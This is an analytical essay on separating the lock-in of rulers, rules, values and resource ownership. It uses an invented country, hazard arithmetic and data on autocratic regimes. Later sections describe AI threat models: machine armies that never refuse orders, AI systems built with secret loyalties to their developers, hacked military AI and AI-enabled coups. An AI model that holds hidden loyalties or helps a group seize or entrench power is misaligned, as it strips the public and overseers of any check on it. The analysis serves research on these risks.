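# Separating the lock-in of rulers, rules, values and resource ownership

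## Four things that can become permanent

Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world has far fewer likely long-run outcomes than before. Most writing about it concerns whole societies, with examples such as a world dictatorship that nobody can overthrow or a moral code that no later generation drops. But one feature of a society can become permanent while others keep changing. Four features come up repeatedly in arguments about permanent outcomes: the people who rule, the rules of government, the values people act on, and the ownership of productive resources. Entrenchment is the broader term for any protection of a feature against change, however weak or brief, and lock-in is its extreme and lasting form.

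In an invented country, Velmark, the president dies after thirty years in power, and a rival from another province takes over his office, army and secret police. The constitution stays the same. Schoolchildren still recite the creed of national unity that the old president's party wrote, and most still believe it. The same sixty families own the coffee land. The ruler and his circle have been replaced, but the country's rules, values and ownership of resources are largely unchanged, so a foreign newspaper overstates the change when it reports the end of an era.

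Suppose that the president lives, and has parliament pass a new constitution that moves all his powers to a council, which he chairs. This changes the rules but keeps the same ruler. Or suppose that the president, the constitution and the landowners all stay the same, but over twenty years the governing party replaces national unity with religious revival as its creed, and comes to believe in it. Or suppose that the president uses an expropriation clause already in the constitution to take the coffee land from the sixty families and give it to village cooperatives. Any of these would be a major change for the country, and asking only whether "the regime" had survived would tell you very little about which one had happened.

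### How to recognise each of the four

The rulers are the person or group that makes the final decisions, whether or not they hold formal office. Formal power, which the law assigns, is often separate from actual power, which rests on money, arms, organisation or control of machines. Velmark's president, for example, could hand the presidency to a cousin tomorrow and keep ruling from the council. One can identify the rulers by seeing who regularly gets their way when powerful people seriously disagree. They could be a party committee, a company's board or, in some scenarios, an AI system.

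The rules of government are the constitution, laws and procedures that determine who decides, how they decide, and how people can change the rules themselves. You can tell that these rules are in force when officials follow the same procedures whoever holds office, even when the result hurts them. If a president ignores the constitution whenever it gets in his way, the actual rule is that the president decides, and the constitution is a poor guide to what would have to change for the country to be governed differently.

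Values are the aims and moral standards that powerful actors or a population act on, including their views on how to revise them. Two groups may firmly hold the same doctrine and answer an opinion poll identically today, but if one thinks open argument should settle such questions and the other thinks doubt is a crime, they have very different prospects of believing something else in a century. Anyone can recite a creed, so people's values show better in what they give up money, comfort or safety for. It also helps to state whose values are meant, because Velmark's schoolchildren may believe in national unity long after the cabinet has stopped.

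Ownership means who holds what share of productive resources, such as land, machines, computing power, companies and, in some scenarios, star systems. The owner is whoever can sell the resource, keep others from using it and collect the income. Property law belongs with the rules of government, because the law and the distribution of ownership can change separately. Velmark could keep its land law unchanged for three centuries while the sixty families gamble away their estates and other people buy them, or it could rewrite the law completely and leave each family with the same land.

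Some arrangements fall under two of these headings. An official religion is both a clause in a constitution and something people believe, and the clause can remain after people stop believing. A royal family that owns the oil fields is both ruler and owner. In such cases, we can ask whether one part would remain if the other ended. If the family could lose the throne and keep the oil, its rule and its ownership have to be assessed separately, because evidence that its rule is permanent is at best indirect evidence that its ownership is.

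*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) draws some of the same distinctions. It covers the problems that a sudden speed-up in technology would bring, and lists concentration of power, lock-in of values and the governance of space as separate challenges. It also notes that a loyal automated army could both keep a leader in power and help him hold his values in place. The paper has no separate heading for the rules of government, and puts AI-enforced treaties under lock-in of values. That seems a poor fit, because a treaty is a rule, and two states with quite different values can sign one and be bound by it for as long as the AI systems work.

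### Three accounts of lock-in

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, which are events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by "which aspects of our future get locked in". The result could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". This is close to what most people would mean by the word, but it doesn't specify who is trying to make the change. An outcome can be impossible for some people to change and easy for others.

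*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) rejects Ord's wording for that reason. Applying it requires deciding whose abilities count and what options those people or machines have, which becomes difficult once somebody has built beings that dislike certain changes. If a robot guard is physically able to open a gate but will never want to, there is no good answer to whether opening the gate is "possible", but it is fairly clear that the gate will stay shut.

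Their own definition therefore uses probability. A feature locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still being unable to foresee the weather or the exact DNA of future people. The observer knows what the powerful want, so the probabilities reflect those wishes. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition. So does the moment when many independent groups set off into space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though nobody then controls all of them.

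Finnveden and colleagues concede a weakness in their definition, which puts a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess in the same class as the settled views of a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it is still willing to. The definition measures how far the future has narrowed, regardless of whether there was a good reason for it.

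In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows of. But he finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but won't. He prefers "persistent path-dependence" and sets three conditions for it: the effect might easily not have occurred had history gone differently, it should be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it should change the expected value of the future. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of path-dependence, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree.

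The three accounts treat differently the case of a dictator with an army of obedient machines who could abdicate at any time but never will. Ord's wording leaves the case unclear, because the situation is almost impossible for the dictator's subjects to change but not for the dictator. Finnveden and colleagues would call it lock-in if the informed observer gave abdication and every other way out only a trivial probability. MacAskill reaches the same result and gives such cases as his reason for changing the vocabulary. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that under a stable world dictatorship, where a successful revolution was possible but very unlikely, humanity would have kept its potential in the strict sense but lost most of the value it could expect.

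The probabilistic definition also has the advantage of applying to any feature. Finnveden and colleagues define "global value lock-in" by applying the general formula to the values of powerful actors. Many values might win out before the event, but only a much smaller subset might afterwards. Rulers, rules and ownership fit the same formula. Suppose the informed observer gives a dozen factions a real chance of ruling Velmark in five hundred years. Then the army replaces its soldiers with machines that obey one family, and the list shrinks to that family and perhaps one rival, so the rulers are locked in. The observer's list of values likely to prevail may be nearly as long as before, because nobody can foresee what the family's descendants will believe. What happens to the constitution and the coffee land may depend on those beliefs. The observer has a separate list for each of the four features,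 and an event can shorten one list a great deal and another hardly at all.

A society limited to a short list can still change. MacAskill gives the example of a society confined to a narrow range of trajectories that themselves involve change, such as cycles of boom and bust. If two dynasties took turns on the throne forever, that would be a lock-in of rulers, even though the ruler would keep changing.

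### Why a single verdict misleads

People often want a single answer about whether a possible future can be reversed, and they usually base it on whichever feature is easiest to see, such as the leader. When Velmark's president dies and a rival replaces him, an observer may conclude that the system was reversible without having learned whether the creed or land ownership can change. An observer can just as easily make the opposite error and judge a system irreversible because nobody can amend its constitution, even though that constitution may provide for elections every four years that do remove governments.

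That second case matters because fixing one thing can keep another open to change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against some causes of change and exposed to others. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to withstand everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Under such an arrangement, the rules stay fixed so that rulers and values can change. The word "irreversible" would cover both this arrangement and the rule of the dictator with the machine army.

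The four can also become permanent at different times. MacAskill describes a government that can at first count on only ten years in power, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and adds that a group might begin by securing only its own position and start locking in specific laws later. Partway through this process, the group may be almost impossible to remove while most laws are not yet permanent. Anyone waiting for the whole outcome to become irreversible would miss the period when the laws could still be changed.

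A feature can also become permanent only in part. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a technology that lets a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources, while the other 99% could still change hands. Neither "reversible" nor "irreversible" describes this well, so it is more useful to state what share is locked in.

The four kinds of lock-in may occur together in practice, because rulers whom nobody can remove may also write the rules, teach their values and take the land. This is a claim about causes, and we can test it only if we describe the four separately.

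### Why artificial general intelligence raises the question for all four

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, as Finnveden and colleagues assume. Others use the term more loosely. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser) reports that OpenAI suggested AGI had arrived or was close with its Astra model in September 2026, and that by some older definitions it came several years earlier. AGI in the strict sense is not here yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

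AGI matters for all four features because the same human limits have kept each of them changing. People die, and they cannot precisely determine what the next generation will value or set up institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes after their death. MacAskill argues that new technology could remove all of these limits. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might desert them. Machines could do that work, and they might also stop people from ageing.

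The rules of government could become permanent through an AGI-enforced institution, in which AI systems interpret and enforce the rules or aims they were built to uphold. In MacAskill's version, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, gives the AGI authority over the military and police machines, and stores copies of it in several places. As later systems learn and change, the original can be reloaded to check whether they still adhere to the constitution.

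Values could persist because most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences. A population might then sincerely support its government because somebody designed it to. On ownership, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if wages shrink as a share of income, people without land or capital will find it much harder to catch up through work. Further in the future, technology might make territory or resources much easier to hold than to take, a state called defence-dominance. If that applies to star systems, the first distribution of them could last indefinitely, apart from changes through gifts and trade.

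MacAskill expects these technologies to arrive within years or decades of one another, because AGI would speed up research generally. Societies that settled their rulers, laws, beliefs and property over centuries, usually one at a time, might then have to decide all four within one lifetime. People may not use these technologies to make those decisions permanent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions lasting at least millions of years would be feasible, but acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build one that its founders could not later change.

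## Stating exactly what is said to be permanent

A claim of permanence can't be judged until it specifies which feature will last, at what level of detail, over what territory and period, and against whose efforts. Most such claims leave some of these open. For example, "The party will rule Velmark forever" identifies the rulers as the lasting feature, but leaves unclear whether a takeover by a rival faction of the party would prove it wrong, whether it covers the northern province with its own militia, and whether the party's congress could vote to dissolve the party.

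Even careful definitions can leave open what is said to be permanent. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, covers cases where AI lets a small group severely disempower most people, creating "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The "order" could be the group's own rule, the institutions it sets up, or its ownership of the data centres. The paper's list of mechanisms is more specific. A head of state might replace generals and officials with loyal AI systems, which would entrench the ruler. Values built into AI systems might also outlast any leader's death. An assessor who found good evidence of the loyal AI systems would learn a lot about the ruler's position but much less about the values.

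### Level of detail

"This leader", "this party" and "one-party rule" may all describe the same government today. If Velmark's generals replace the president with his deputy, this leader's rule ends but the party's continues. If the army bans the party and sets up another as the only legal one, this party's rule ends but one-party rule continues.

If a narrow description implies a broader one, the broader one is at least as likely to stay true. Velmark has one-party rule for as long as the present party is the only legal one, so one-party rule will last at least as long as that party's monopoly. The party's rule may not last as long as the leader's, however, because a leader can abolish his party and govern through the army.

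This makes it easy to reach almost any verdict by choosing how to describe what lasts. "Some people in Velmark will have more power than others" will probably be true in three thousand years, but it isn't a useful prediction. MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay that a definition of lock-in will include things that clearly aren't lock-in if it is too permissive about what counts as the same state, and will miss real cases if it is too strict. He suggests that the American founders may have made some liberal values last for an extremely long time, since those values have survived for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". That is plausible for the general idea that citizens have rights against their government, but false for the founders' views on who counted as a citizen.

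The right level of description depends on what the reader cares about. A political prisoner in Velmark has more reason to care about one-party rule than about which party rules, while the president's cousin may care only about whether the president stays in power. At any level, it helps to write down in advance which events would count as the end of the feature, because it is tempting afterwards to redefine the feature as whatever survived.

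### Territory and period

MacAskill thinks a single country could use AI systems to lock in its own arrangements without dominating the world. For the lock-in to last indefinitely, though, the country would have to become the dominant power or keep a stable share of global power. Anyone who claims that Velmark's arrangements are permanent therefore has to consider its neighbours as well. This wouldn't apply to a world government unless there were alien civilisations.

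The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so we can't assume its dominance would last forever. Finnveden and colleagues, in *AGI and Lock-in*, also consider aliens the most likely thing to upset an otherwise locked-in civilisation. But they count values as locked in if the values stay in place for at least millions of years and this substantially affects how good the long-run future is. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Hanson's objection counts against the claim that lock-in would last forever, but not against the claim that it could last a million years, which is permanent enough for almost every practical purpose.

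### Against whose efforts

Suppose Velmark puts its army and police under AI systems built to enforce the constitution, and the constitution can change only if seven named council members all agree. A coup, a million protesters or an invasion by a neighbour would fail to change it, but the seven could rewrite all of it whenever they agreed to. This is the kind of partial stability Finnveden and colleagues describe, because the constitution is safe from everything except certain people's decisions. If the electorate held the council's power instead, the same AI systems would protect the constitution from generals just as well, but it could change at every election.

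The claim that nobody can change an arrangement needs different evidence from the claim that nobody will. To support the first, an assessor would look at who commands the machines, whether anyone else could build rival ones, and what the amendment procedure allows. The second can be true even when some people could make the change, so the assessor also has to know what those people want, how likely they are to change their minds, and who will succeed them.

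Stead and Hobbs describe entrenched power as power that "others" cannot easily contest or override. This leaves out the possibility that rulers will change their own minds. The omission makes sense for their purpose, since people aren't much freer because their master might relent, but it would be a mistake in a forecast. For example, a constitution that no outsider can change may still not last long if the seven council members who can change it are inclined to do so.

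### Hazard and half-life

Once a claim specifies all this, we can express it as a probability. The hazard is the probability that a feature ends in a given year, provided it has lasted until then. If the hazard is h every year, the feature survives each year with probability 1 − h, and T years with probability (1 − h)^T. With a hazard of 2%, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 34 years (the half-life) and to 13% after a century. With a hazard of 0.1%, the half-life is about 693 years.

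The arithmetic can also be reversed to get an annual probability from a forecast over a longer period. The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* does this with the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity won't survive the century, which comes to about 0.69% a year if the risk is constant.

Some invented hazards for Velmark show how much the level of detail matters.

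| What lasts | Yearly hazard | Half-life | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| This leader's rule | 5% | 14 years | 8% |
| This party's sole rule | 1.5% | 46 years | 47% |
| One-party rule | 0.5% | 138 years | 78% |

Whose efforts count matters just as much. Suppose that Velmark's constitution faces a yearly hazard of 0.1% from coups, 0.1% from invasion and 1% from a unanimous vote of the seven-member council. The total is about 1.2%, for a half-life of 57 years. Without the council's vote, the hazard is 0.2% and the half-life about 346 years. A forecast that gives the longer figure without saying that it leaves out the council is badly misleading.

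A feature of society that has a constant yearly chance of ending is not permanent, however small that chance is. At 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting ten thousand years is about one in 22,000. Likewise, Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to enter one eventually. A free society with a 0.1% yearly chance of locking in some feature has a 50% chance of doing so within 693 years.

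In practice, nobody knows the hazard. Suppose an observer thinks the annual hazard of one-party rule is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. To find the chance that it lasts a millennium, the observer should calculate the chance of survival under each hazard and average the results. This gives about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the hazard is low. Averaging the hazards first, to 1.05%, would wrongly give a chance of less than one in thirty thousand.

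Survival is also evidence about which hazard is correct. If one-party rule lasts a century, the observer should raise the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to about 87%. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) analyses this pattern, in which things that have lasted longer can be expected to last longer still. He shows that it can arise even when a thing's hazard is constant, because the observer is learning that it was sturdy all along. A group of regimes can likewise show a falling hazard with age while no single regime becomes safer, because the fragile ones collapse first. So a long record is a reason to expect a longer future, but it doesn't show that a government has made itself more secure.

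A feature can also last long after the event that established it has stopped making much difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney distinguishes the persistence of a state, meaning a low probability per unit of time of leaving it, from the persistence of its opposite. Suppose one-party rule in Velmark has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, which gives it a half-life of 693 years, but without it the country would have a 2% chance each year of falling into it anyway. The original takeover's effect on the chance of one-party rule then shrinks by 2.1% a year and has a half-life of only about 33 years. Preventing the takeover would be worth much less than the 693-year half-life suggests.

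### Lock-in escape velocity

For a lock-in to be permanent, its hazard (the chance that it ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then) must fall fast enough. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which successive periods of lock-in last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, is an argument that this could happen.

He gives no figure for how likely the leaders are to survive each period. If the chance of failure is 5% in each period, the probability that they survive ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 0.95^10, about 60%. If the chance had stayed at 5% for every ten years, surviving that long would be practically impossible. But their survival still isn't permanent, because the probability falls to 36% after twenty periods, roughly ten million years, and keeps falling towards zero.

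Now suppose that the chance of failure halves each period, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on. However many periods there are, these chances never add up to more than 10%, so the leaders have at least a 90% chance of surviving for ever (about 90.3%). More generally, Ord says in a footnote that something has a non-zero chance of lasting for ever if its cumulative hazard over all future time stays below some finite limit.

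From one period to the next, the yearly hazard halves in the 5% case and falls to a quarter of its previous level in the case that leads to permanence. The question is therefore whether rulers could keep improving their security that quickly. Finnveden and colleagues offer some support for the idea that rulers could improve it at all. A dominant group wouldn't need the resources or technology for complete stability at the start, because it could learn to build more stable AI systems over time. But a single danger that the rulers can't reduce is enough to rule out lasting forever. If that danger has a one-in-a-million chance of ending their rule each year, their half-life is at most about 693,000 years.

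Another objection is that the argument seems to hold the rulers' motivations constant. A commenter raised it in reply to *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a short 2025 post in which MacAskill restated the argument. MacAskill partly answers it in the Forethought essay, where he says that whatever you value, keeping power helps you protect or promote it. That seems right about power, but it doesn't carry over to laws and values. A president who has lost faith in national unity still has reason to stay in office but not to keep teaching the creed, so the case for escape velocity is stronger for rulers than for their beliefs.

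MacAskill also proposes a benign version, in which a world convention spends a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year before delegates renegotiate it. The same commenter thought this looked like a slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. That depends on who is allowed to let the constitution lapse at each renewal, and whether they ever would.

### Testing whether two features are separate

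Rulers may keep power while their values change, so an assessor needs to know how far the survival of the values depends on the rulers. One test is to choose a period, such as a century, and estimate how likely the values are to persist if the rulers stay in power and how likely they are to persist if the rulers fall.

In one invented case, Velmark's creed of national unity has a 0.85 chance of lasting the century if the ruling party stays in power and a 0.75 chance if it falls. The creed's survival depends little on the rulers because churches, schools and families teach it too, and most of the party's rivals share it. In a second case, hardly anyone believes the creed, and people recite it for fear of the police. Its chance of lasting is still 0.85 if the party stays in power but only 0.10 if it falls, so the survival of these values depends heavily on the rulers.

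An observer who looked only at Velmark under the party would see the same 0.85 chance that the creed persists in both cases. The cases differ once we include the chance that the party loses power. If the party has a 60% chance of staying in power, the creed's overall chance of persisting is 0.81 in the nearly separate case and 0.55 in the dependent one. If the party's chance is only 20%, the figures are 0.77 and 0.25. A forecast of the creed therefore depends mostly on the party's prospects in the dependent case and very little on them in the nearly separate one.

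The result depends on what "fall" means. The creed may easily survive a palace coup that brings in the president's deputy, but have little chance after a revolution that drives out the whole party. A large gap also doesn't prove that the rulers keep the creed alive. A foreign conquest might remove the party and ban the creed at the same time, so the two would tend to end together even if neither supported the other. A better test of whether the rulers are the cause is to imagine them falling through an accident that leaves everything else in place.

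### Where the numbers could come from

Assassination attempts come close to such an accident, because luck partly decides whether an attempt succeeds. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) studied attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004. A country whose autocrat was assassinated was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. This is good evidence that rules of government depend partly on who rules. It is weaker evidence about values, or about what happens when a whole party falls.

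For most features, the only evidence is how long similar things have lasted. Ord describes a simple method by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who assumed that we are observing a thing at a random moment in its life. This implies a 95% chance that its remaining time is between one thirty-ninth of its age and thirty-nine times its age. Gott tried the method on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, and 94% left office within the predicted range, assuming that the few still in power in 2016 would be gone by their hundredth birthdays. But the ranges are enormous. For a president who has ruled Velmark for thirty years, the method gives a range of nine more months to 1,170 more years.

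Expertise can improve long-range forecasts on some subjects. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

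Evidence on longer forecasts is scarcer, partly because a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts for more than a century ahead. Institutions enforced by AGI have no track record, and the arguments that they would be more stable than past governments are based on how they would work.

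The numbers in the test will therefore usually be somebody's judgement, so it is more honest to give ranges. Velmark's creed might have a 0.85 chance of surviving if the party stays. If its chance of surviving the party's fall is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.40, the creed depends heavily on the party even at the top of that range. If the range is 0.30 to 0.80, the assessor doesn't yet know whether the creed is separate from the party.

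## Judging whether rulers are entrenched

A claim that rulers are entrenched may concern a person, the family or party around that person, or a type of regime such as military rule. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) presents a data set that distinguishes these. It defines an autocratic regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and whether that group can restrain them. The Somoza family's whole period in power in Nicaragua counts as one regime, although the leader and the electoral rules changed. Iran had been an autocracy for its entire independent history, but under two regimes, because clerics replaced the Shah and his advisers in 1979. A regime also ends if officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta from another in a country where politics is divided along ethnic lines, even though soldiers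 govern before and after.

A regime in this sense is closer to a group of rulers than to a constitution, so evidence about how long regimes last mainly helps predict whether a ruling group will survive, and only indirectly whether the laws will.

### Finding the people who decide

Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012, but *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) treats Vladimir Putin as the country's leader in those years too, because he had the most political influence. An observer who looked only at who held the presidency would have recorded handovers of power in 2008 and 2012.

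Geddes and colleagues look past formal titles by asking factual questions, such as who controls the security services and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. A general who can jail his colleagues has much more power than one whom they can overrule, even if both have the same title. In Velmark, the president could give his office to a cousin and go on ruling from the council, so the question there is whose orders the secret police would follow if the two men disagreed.

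These questions suit governments that rely on force. They may not work as well for a scenario that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In it, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better state handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. Elections could regularly bring in new presidents without changing who rules the country.

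80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a more detailed scenario, in which an invented company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats on a council that directs American AI development and supplies the council's computer systems. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. At this point, seeing who gets their way in a serious disagreement would correctly identify the rulers. But by the end of the story, systems under the executives' control brief the officials and advise the citizens, and hardly anyone notices anything to disagree about. Asking who can remove whom would then be a better test. If the owners of the AI systems can end a politician's career, and neither politicians nor voters can take the systems away from them, the owners are the rulers.

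Hadshar accepts that this would be far more extreme than anything in history, and says she wouldn't be very concerned about it if AI stopped improving. Her prediction depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, which would leave most people with no labour to withhold. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that competition might keep many companies at the frontier, and then there may be no small group to find.

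### How often a regime ends with its leader

The fall of a ruler is poor evidence that the ruling group has lost power, and even poorer evidence that autocracy has ended. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people, and recorded when and how each one ended. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. When a regime ended, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

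How closely a leader's survival is tied to the regime's depends on the kind of autocracy. In monarchies, leaders had about a 5% chance of losing power each year, leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions, while the monarchy itself had about a 2% chance of ending. If these rates were constant, the half-life would be about 14 years for leaders and 34 years for monarchies. Military rulers fell at 16% to 20% a year and military regimes at about 13%, which gives the regimes a half-life of five years on the same assumption. In personalist dictatorships, where one person controls policy and appointments, leaders and regimes fell at similar rates.

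Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue in *When Dictators Die* that death in office, unlike most other kinds of exit, rarely creates an opening for change. They examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and gave the main figures in an article for Good Authority, a political science website.

| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
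| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the prime minister took over smoothly, although under the constitution the chairman of the Senate should have succeeded him. The ruling group kept its power by ignoring the succession rule.

The table compares secure regimes with shaky ones, as well as deaths with other exits, so it doesn't show that a dictator's survival makes little difference. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that an autocrat who dies in office leaves behind people who had chosen to support him and who want to keep their privileges. Coups and revolts tend to happen where that support has already failed. Jones and Olken's study of assassination attempts is a better test of the leader's own effect, and it found that his death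 made a move towards democracy more likely.

The averages also combine dictatorships with very different risks of collapse. Highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or army, collapsed in 22% of cases when the leader died, compared with 6% for dictatorships with stronger institutions. The death of Velmark's president will probably change very little about who runs the country if he governs through a well-organised party, but the chance of collapse is closer to one in five if he governs through personal favours.

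Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 181 leaders, excluding monarchs, who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. A year after leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years left power, for whatever reason, the same regime was still in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country had become a democracy in 24%. For leaders who had ruled for less than twenty years, the country had become a democracy in 48% of cases. They suggest this is because long-serving autocrats survive by weakening the institutions and civil society that a democracy would later need. If so, a ruler can make autocracy more durable after he has gone, even if he has secured nothing for his own party or family.

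### Nazarbayev's Kazakhstan

Nursultan Nazarbayev became head of Soviet Kazakhstan's Communist Party in 1989 and its president the following year. The official ideology was Marxism-Leninism, the constitution was Soviet, and the state owned nearly all the land and industry. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, his government replaced communism with Kazakh nation-building, adopted new constitutions in 1993 and 1995, and sold much of the state's property to private owners. Nazarbayev stayed president until March 2019. Evidence in 1989 that he was secure in power would not have been evidence that the Soviet system would last.

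He may have stayed in power partly because he gave up the rest of the Soviet system. If he had insisted on keeping Soviet doctrine and property law in 1992, the Soviet Union would not have been there to support him.

Nazarbayev continued to rule after resigning the presidency. He had chosen his successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and he kept the chairmanship of the Security Council. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, he remained the leader in charge from that post. In January 2022, a rise in fuel prices set off large protests. Tokayev used them to force Nazarbayev out of the chairmanship and to arrest powerful allies of his, including the intelligence chief, Karim Massimov. The rest of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev, and Nazarbayev's family lost much of its wealth and status.

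Nazarbayev's rule therefore ended almost three years after his presidency did. It is less clear whether the regime ended too. Geddes and colleagues count a change of leader as a change of regime only if the leading group also changes. Tokayev was Nazarbayev's own choice, which suggests that only the leader changed, but the arrests removed part of the inner circle. Either way, Tokayev, like Nazarbayev, had risen through the existing system.

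### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Nazarbayev lost his position when the people he relied on shifted their support to someone else. AI could remove this check on rulers by making such people unnecessary. Hadshar notes that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon now needs many others to cooperate. Running Amazon takes about 1.5 million people, according to 80,000 Hours, and an autocrat's army and civil service may take as many, some of whom can always refuse.

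*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes between rebellions that succeed because soldiers or other essential supporters join in or stand aside, and rebellions that could defeat a loyal army. Machines aligned with the regime would not desert, and a large enough advantage in force would defeat anyone still willing to fight. Among the leaders in *After Putin* who had ruled for at least twenty years, revolts removed 24% and coups 10%. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that revolts, too, usually succeed because the security forces refuse to protect the leader from a crowd or step in to remove him. An army that never refused orders would therefore protect a ruler from the public as well as from his generals.

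The same technology could put a new group in power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines this danger. According to 80,000 Hours, a government might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, a developer might give its systems secret loyalties, or someone might hack the systems. Coups are usually difficult because the plotters have to win over many people, which these plotters wouldn't need to do.

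These routes also threaten a ruler who already has a machine army. A president who has replaced his generals with machines no longer needs to fear the generals, but he does need to trust whoever built the machines and can change their instructions. If the builders have secretly made the machines loyal to themselves, they become the actual rulers when the machines replace the soldiers, and the president may not find out for years. Someone judging whether he is entrenched would need to know who trains the next version of the system and whether anyone else can inspect it.

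AI might also make rulers less safe for a time. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, if AI speeds up research and politics, human leaders could face as much turmoil in one year as they would now face over a much longer period. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this gives leaders a reason to invest heavily in stability early on, even if they only want to keep power and live out their natural lives.

### Ageing and succession

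Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow will grow old, and age may already be a more important limit than it used to be. Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a great deal would change if rulers stopped ageing. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan argues that such states must expose potential successors to the outside world to keep up with their rivals, but that what the successors see there demoralises them. He therefore thinks the great technological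 danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. He has put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders, to estimate how much factors such as age raise or lower the chance of losing power at any moment. He then used it to model a world in which authoritarian leaders don't age. Their average time in power rose by four years, from about twelve. By his account, new dictators are in great danger from their enemies, become safer as they get rid of competitors, and then face a slowly rising risk, partly from ageing. But relatively few die at home in bed, because the powerful people around them usually remove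 them first.

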